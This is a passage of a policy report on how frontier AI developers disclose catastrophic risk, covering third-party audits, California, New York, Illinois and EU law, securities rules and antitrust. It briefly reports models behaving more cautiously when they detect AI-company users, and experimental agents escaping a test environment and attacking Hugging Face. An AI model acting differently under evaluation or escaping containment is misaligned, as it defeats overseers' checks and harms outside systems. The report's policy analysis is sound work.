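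Auditors do not yet have common criteria. Each company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due. Because those standards are internal, the auditor may be able to report only that the company meets a standard it wrote for itself. Controls must cover "critical areas", but Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that nobody has defined the term. The companies agreed in September to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so common criteria may follow.

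The board committee will see the results, but the commitments as announced do not provide for publishing them, so outsiders won't be able to use them to compare companies. It is still useful for the auditor to report directly to independent directors. At Shell, staff had left an unfavourable audit out of a briefing to the board's audit committee.

The accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirements, although President Trump called it morally binding. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and meet its commitment before the auditor had examined anything.

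### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

Even a good audit achieves little if the company ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) looked for public evidence of how companies respond to evaluations. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

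Casper and his co-authors kept the 211 findings that were adverse, came from empirical tests, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and could indicate a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these 179 (86 percent), they found no specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly attributed to the finding.

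The 86 percent figure is best read as a measure of how often outsiders cannot confirm that a company acted on a finding, not of how often companies ignored findings. A company that quietly fixed a problem, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Companies have reasons to stay quiet, since announcing a fix also reveals the weakness. Outside testing can lead to changes, as when OpenAI supplied a new version of GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio had tested an early one, though the new version came after the study period.

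Governments responded even less forcefully. The researchers found evidence that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had influenced policy, and only one of those cases involved binding action. Most AI evaluators can publish a finding but cannot make the company reply, as the SEC can with its comment letters.

### What AI auditors lack

The most basic gap is the lack of agreed methods, because the other gaps can't be filled without them. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), reports that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. METR had to devise its own grades. A professional body can discipline an engineer for departing from accepted practice, but it would struggle to discipline an AI auditor without an agreed definition of competent practice. For the same reason, a credential would currently show little more than that its holder had passed a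 course.

Personal liability would also work differently for AI. Suppose an auditor would lose everything they own, $2 million, if a company they approved caused a catastrophe. If the company's true risk of catastrophe is 0.5 percent a year, the auditor's expected loss is $10,000 a year (0.005 × $2 million), which a single fee could easily exceed. Liability would be more effective for faults that someone can prove without a catastrophe, such as falsely claiming to have run a test or hiding a financial interest in the developer.

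Finding enough experts will be difficult too. Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. Without someone who understands how the company trains its models, for example, the team can't audit that work. In 2008 the SEC heard the same objection to independent reserves evaluation, that there were too few experts. Canada requires such evaluation anyway, but it could draw on petroleum engineers who already worked for consultancies, whereas many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the developers.

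A small number of evaluators could do more if they worked inside the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this in September as a way to verify a slowdown in AI development. The evaluators would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish what they found. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable.

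Chiodo partly supports the idea because he thinks auditors need to talk to people more than they need documents. He argues that giving them a million documents is as useless as giving them none. But he worries that auditors who have a desk at the company and join its Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She also expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial, regardless of the policy.

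An evaluator who takes no money from an AI developer may still depend on it for access, and may soften a report to get invited back. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce their dependence on any one developer for fees or access, though each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works.

Embedded evaluators may also see unusually good behaviour from the models. In August, the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that models behave differently depending on who appears to be using them. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. An evaluator using a company account might therefore see slightly more cautious behaviour than the public does. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the user, so evaluators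 would find this effect hard to spot.

### A public system or a profession?

A Belfer Center paper compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It recommends formal mechanisms, modelled on those sectors, to give evaluators the evidence they need, make companies respond to serious findings and fix the problems, and check the repairs afterwards. These mechanisms probably require a public body, because a private evaluator cannot compel a company to open its records.

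Developers could object that they would spend their time answering doubtful findings. The load seems manageable, since the study reported 179 significant findings over 42 months, or about four a month for the whole industry. The number would grow if evaluators knew that companies had to reply, and somebody would need to screen out weak findings. A harder objection is that a government may lack the experts or the will to run such a system. Under existing arrangements, only one of the 211 adverse findings led to binding action.

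Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, would rely more on professional standards. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that the White House accord does not specify who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of auditors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. She also wants each report to state what the auditor examined, what it left out and what it found.

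This could start sooner because it needs no new law. The American accountants' institute (AICPA) and the certification company AIUC already offer a combined service in which accountants examine a company's security controls, while technical testers assess its AI agents and retest them every quarter.

Desai has a commercial interest because her firm sells AI assurance, but her criticism of the accord is right. Her solution still lets the developer choose and pay the auditor, which is a weakness. If each auditor has a 30 percent chance of approving a weak safety case, a company that consults three independent auditors and uses the most favourable opinion has a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent, chance of approval. Companies would find this harder if they had to disclose every auditor they approached and explain any change of auditor.

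Accountants' experience may not transfer to the hardest questions either. They know how to test whether a company follows its own controls, but that doesn't qualify them to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Desai accepts that audits need both kinds of expertise. Professional standards don't guarantee a sound audit even in accounting. They were long established when Enron's auditors approved its accounts.

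Desai's plan would improve the auditors but could not make a company act on their findings. The Belfer plan would make companies respond to findings, but competent people would still have to produce them. Canada's oil rules combine professional discipline with legal compulsion. AI rules could start with the duty to reply, because a regulator can check whether a developer has published a dated answer to a finding long before anyone agrees on what an AI auditor should know.

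## What can the law do now about a false or missing risk disclosure?

California has banned materially false statements about catastrophic risk from AI since January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine developers. But none of these laws defines "low" risk or requires developers to publish a probability. Developers that sell shares must also avoid misleading investors, whose interests differ from the public's.

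### Four laws side by side

The American laws put most of their duties on "large frontier developers", which train the models that need the most computing power and had revenue above $500 million the year before. Illinois modelled its law largely on California's and New York's, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York amended its law to match California's more closely.

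| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who must disclose | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models |
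| What | Safety framework, report on each new model, risk assessments, serious incidents | Much the same | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit | Serious incidents; under the code, a framework and model reports |
| To whom | Public; Office of Emergency Services | Public; new office in the Department of Financial Services | Public; emergency agency; attorney general | The Commission's AI Office; summaries for the public where needed |
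| Number or common threshold | None | None so far | None | None; each company defines its own measurable tiers |
| False statement | Materially false or misleading, unless made in good faith and reasonable | Modelled on California's | Modelled on California's | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Civil penalties | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
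| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; Department of Financial Services | Attorney general | European Commission |

California's law doesn't prescribe a format for risk disclosures. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a developer that already publishes its risk assessments in system cards counts as complying. Developers can therefore keep describing risk in incompatible ways.

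The American penalties are small because lawmakers cut them. California's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed, according to a State Assembly analysis, and New York cut its maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company with $12 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 44 minutes, so California's penalty for a single false statement would hardly affect its accounts. California can seek a penalty for each violation, so a long series of false statements would cost more. The EU's maximum for the same company would be $360 million.

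### A duty to follow your own framework

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Suppose Company A promises not to release a model that answers more than one in 20 dangerous requests, while Company B promises "appropriate safeguards". If both then release models that answer one in 10, A has broken the law but B probably hasn't, even though the two models are equally easy to misuse. A would then have good reason to adopt B's vaguer wording the next year.

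Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the main gap in the law, arguing that SB 53 has no standard for the quality of a company's commitments and no way to verify that the company keeps them. It adds that SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use. The gap could spread to federal law because, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the state laws are influencing a possible federal bill.

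A dispute in February 2026 showed how vague wording can protect a developer. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misalignment at that level and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't. It conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" on this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

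Even OpenAI's reading depends on long-range autonomy, which the company said it had no definitive way to assess. It said it relied on proxy tests and expert judgement instead. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a violation would be embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

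Illinois will add an annual independent audit. The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that the auditor can see unredacted versions of whatever the company publishes under the law. The audit should catch a company that breaks a clear promise. But Company B would pass, because the audit tests whether companies comply "with their own standards" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026).

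New York may be best placed to close the gap. California's legislature dropped rulemaking power for the attorney general from the final version of SB 53, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) explains that New York's law gives rulemaking power to a new office inside the state's financial regulator. That office could try to require every developer to assess the same event over the same period, though nobody has tested how far its power extends.

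California may also go further. In November its government recommended that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards, and that developers undergo independent testing throughout training and deployment. Governor Newsom had already signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents the baseline standards as a proposal, so for now developers are still judged against their own frameworks.

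### What the EU code adds

The EU's code of practice specifies some of what a developer's framework must contain. Under Measure 4.1, the developer must define "risk tiers" for each of four dangers: cyberattack, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The tiers must be measurable, refer to what the model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. The developer must then justify why staying within the tiers keeps each risk, and all the risks together, acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must not go ahead.

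Company B's "appropriate safeguards" would fail this test because nobody can measure them. The duty not to proceed also fills the gap that Americans for Responsible Innovation found in SB 53. The developer must explain its reasoning to the AI Office, which can then object to a weak tier before anything goes wrong.

The code still lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. One developer could set its highest cyber tier at "can shut down a national power grid without human help". That is measurable, at least in a simulation, but a model might not reach it until long after it had become dangerous. Another developer could choose the 32-step network attack. Both would have a measurable tier that their models had not reached. With no common number to apply, the AI Office would have to decide whether the first company's justification was good enough by comparing it with the second's.

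Developers can also refuse to sign the code. Meta refused in 2025 and must show by other means that it complies with the AI Act. Since the full reports go to the AI Office, outsiders may never learn which tiers the office questioned.

### The case for flexibility

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, defends SB 53's approach. Policymakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, since they have most of the expertise, but makes them disclose evidence that governments can check and use to write better rules later. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

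One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. The argument is still strong for test methods, because a test can become inadequate for new models within months.

The argument is much weaker against common definitions. A rule that every developer must assess the chance of more than 50 deaths over the next 12 months doesn't prescribe a test, and new models won't make it obsolete. Common definitions would also help with Carnegie's main aim, because governments can't learn much from evidence they can't compare. The report acknowledges that California must still decide how detailed the frameworks should be, and calls for a stronger system for evaluating models.

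### The first cases

In July 2026, hundreds of experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Less than seven weeks later he sued OpenAI, as his office announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

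The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled people about how carefully it tested its models. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies, and learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

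The front page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition law and its law on public nuisance, not SB 53. An unfair competition claim can rest on the breach of another statute, so SB 53 may still come into the case. The unfair competition law has advantages for the state because it covers misleading business statements of any kind, does not require proof of intent to deceive, and has no exemption for good-faith statements. The maximum penalty is only $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each person misled as a separate violation, so a false assurance to 10,000 customers could cost a company up to $25 million.

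The state's case against OpenAI resembles the SEC's case against Shell over Gorgon, in which the SEC compared the company's claims with its contracts and plans. A court can compare OpenAI's claim of "constant oversight" with its logs without deciding how likely a catastrophe was. But the court would need those logs, and the state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

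Other plaintiffs also rely on general consumer law. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they concealed the dangers of ChatGPT and suppressed internal warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). In November, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law, seeking an injunction. Private plaintiffs under that law must show that they themselves have lost money or property, which may be difficult when the main complaint is about a future catastrophe.

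No regulator appears to have penalised a developer under SB 53 or the AI Act for a false risk disclosure. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force.

### What developers must tell investors

Securities law also punishes false statements, and it is much older than the AI laws. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are listed companies, and SpaceX has published a prospectus. Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the document a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public. It made the filing public on 26 October.

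Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's S-1, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They run to 69,800 words, more than four times as many as in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The risks include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic also warns that AI systems could act harmfully "at scale without human intervention", and that its models may improve too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place.

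Those warnings use "could" and "may", which are accurate whether the chance is one in a million or one in five. SEC rules require a company to describe its material risks but not to estimate their probability. The SEC has detailed disclosure rules for oil, gas and mining companies but no equivalent for AI developers.

A fact is "material" if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an event that may never happen, the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that materiality depends on both its probability and its magnitude for the company. This test is close to an expected-harm calculation. It comes from an earlier case about a mining company that played down its discovery of ore.

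Suppose Company C, with its 0.5 percent yearly risk of catastrophe, is worth $400 billion and a catastrophe would destroy it. The expected loss to investors is $2 billion a year, or 0.5 percent of the company's value. Accountants often start from 5 percent when they judge whether a misstatement is material. A court would not apply that figure mechanically, and many investors would want to know about any chance of losing everything. But the company could still reasonably argue that the risk was too small to matter to investors.

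The main antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, prohibits false statements of material fact and half-truths, which mislead by leaving something out. Silence alone doesn't violate it. The rule applies to private share sales as well as public ones, so it also covers developers that have not listed. The person suing must show that the company intended to deceive or was reckless. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a false S-1 without proving intent. A false statement about safety therefore exposes Anthropic to more liability in its S-1 than on its website.

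A risk warning can also be a half-truth. In a 2021 case about Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that a company may mislead investors if it describes a danger as something that could happen when it knows it already has. An AI developer would risk misleading investors in the same way if it warned that its agents "could" attack outside systems but left out attacks it had already discovered.

Congress gave predictions extra protection in 1995. Investors can't sue over a forward-looking statement if the company labelled it as one and added meaningful warnings, or if they can't prove that the company knew it was false. This protection doesn't apply to initial public offerings, cases that the SEC brings, or statements about the present. For example, it could cover "we expect a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe next year" but not "our filters cover every product", which the company could have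 checked.

### Why investors' losses are a poor guide

Securities law addresses harm to investors, which can be far smaller than the harm to everyone else. The news site The State of AI argues that the law's rules on materiality and predictions assume the worst outcome is financial.

Suppose Company C can add $50 billion to its value by releasing a new model. There is a 1 percent chance that the model causes a catastrophe that wipes out the company's $400 billion and does $10 trillion of damage to other people. On average, shareholders gain

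0.99 × $50 billion − 0.01 × $400 billion = $45.5 billion.

Other people lose $100 billion on average (0.01 × $10 trillion), before counting any benefit they get from the model. Shareholders who knew this could still vote for the release. So even an accurate disclosure to investors might not protect the public, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth.

Insurance might normally make the company pay in advance for some of the wider damage. But according to the non-profit groups' lawsuit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic's amended S-1 warns that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

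A smaller disaster might not matter to investors. A cyberattack that did $1 billion of damage would count as catastrophic under SB 53, but paying for it would cost a company worth $2 trillion only 0.05 percent of its value. Investors can also lose money when the public is in no danger, for instance if a developer delays a profitable model to run more tests.

Investors who sue must usually show that the share price fell when the truth came out. If a developer falsely reports a low risk and no harm occurs for ten years, investors have nothing to claim. Even if harm does occur, any damages go to people who bought the developer's shares, not to the people who were hurt.

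### Three invented statements

Suppose a listed developer, Company D, makes one of the statements below. Once the New York and Illinois laws are in force, the results there should be much the same as in California.

| Statement and background | SB 53 | EU AI Act | Securities law |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic risk from our models is low", with no definition | Hard to prove false | The code accepts a verbal estimate, but the AI Office can ask for the evidence | Usually too vague to support a claim |
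| "0.5 percent a year", a careful estimate that later tests raise to 2.5 percent | Protected if reasonable | Company must update its assessment; a fine is unlikely | Protected as an honest opinion |
| "0.1 percent a year", a week after its own assessors agreed on 2 percent | Strong case | Strong case if it gave the figure to the Commission | Strong case if investors lost money |

The vague statement is the safest of the three for Company D, because a prosecutor who found the assessors' memo would still have to show that 2 percent isn't "low". The strongest challenge would be to the basis for the claim. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about an S-1, the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion. If Company D called the risk low without testing its newest model, investors could argue that "low" implied it had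 tested the model.

The law protects careful estimates well everywhere, as it should, since otherwise no company would publish one. But California's exemption covers only statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable under the circumstances. A company that makes an honest oversight has acted in good faith, but its statement may still be unreasonable. A case like Anthropic's February rating for known chemical and biological weapons, which overlooked the platforms with no filters, could test this. SB 53 was already in force, and a regulator might ask whether a reasonable developer would have checked the setting. Company D would lose its protection if it kept repeating 0.5 percent after accepting the new tests.

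In the third case, the prosecutor only has to show that Company D believed one number and published another. Nobody has to know the true probability of catastrophe. The main legal advantage of numbers over labels is that a company's own records can show that the company didn't believe the number it published, even when events can't prove that number wrong.

One alarming memo would not be enough to show that Company D's disclosure was false. If nine of its ten assessors had answered 0.1 percent and the tenth 2 percent, the median would be 0.1 percent and the average 0.29 percent. Company D could honestly publish 0.1 percent if it said that this was the median. But calling it the company's "expected risk", which is the average, would understate that risk by almost two-thirds.

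### The incentive to say less

A lawyer who read those three results would tell Company D to publish "low". A comment on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban on false statements encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, since silence is safer.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish the results of their risk assessments with each new model, so they can't stay completely silent about risk. It doesn't require them to give interviews, write blog posts or offer numerical risk estimates. Executives might stop doing so because developers' own warnings can be used against them in court, as in the non-profit groups' lawsuit. The evidence there includes a 2025 remark by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that there was about a 25 percent chance of AI going "really, really badly".

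Amodei's figure was about the future of AI as a whole, while Anthropic's "low" ratings cover its own models, though the two can seem contradictory when the figure is taken out of context. Neither the figure nor the ratings specify a period or a defined event, so a court could not easily decide whether they conflict. Precise definitions would help expose dishonest disclosures and protect honest companies from unfounded claims.

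The good-faith exemption should reassure companies that want to publish estimates, but only if they expect courts to apply it generously. No court has done so yet. For now, developers have a reason to stay silent, because the more candid they are, the more they give their opponents to quote. A rule requiring every large developer to publish a range would remove that advantage.

Confidentiality also limits what the public learns. Large developers in California must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risk from models they use internally. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers removed these assessments from the public disclosure rules and made the summaries confidential. Yet the Hugging Face attack came from experimental models inside a company. Developers may also redact public documents to protect trade secrets or security, but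 they must describe what they removed and keep the original for five years.

Some of this secrecy is justified because a detailed account of a weak safeguard would help an attacker, but a figure such as "0.1 to 1 percent a year" would not. A regulator that received confidential summaries from five companies, each using its own definitions, could not compare them any better than the public can.

### May competitors agree on what "low" means?

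Developers could agree on common definitions themselves, as petroleum engineers did through their professional society. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes the developers' recent commitment with the White House as a path towards a self-regulation standard. But US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are not a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids led to unsafe buildings.

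An agreement that "low" means less than 0.1 percent a year should be fairly safe legally, because each company could still release whatever it liked and customers could compare models more easily. An agreement that nobody will release a model above 0.1 percent is much riskier legally, because it limits what the companies sell. Developers would also need to be careful about what they discussed while drafting the definitions, because sharing release dates, prices or plans for unreleased models could help them coordinate in ways unrelated to safety.

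Companies that help write a shared definition can use it to harm a competitor. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable after people connected with one manufacturer used their positions on its boiler-safety committee to make a rival's product look unsafe. Developers that keep their models on their own servers could likewise define "effective safeguards" so that no downloadable model would qualify. Downloadable models may well be riskier, but a committee of competing developers is poorly placed to judge how much riskier they are.

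The companies would face less antitrust risk if a public body adopted the definitions, as the SEC did with the oil industry's wording in 1978. Antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby the government together, even for rules that would benefit them. Developers could therefore draft a common definition of "low" and ask New York's new office to adopt it, while each still decided for itself which models to release.
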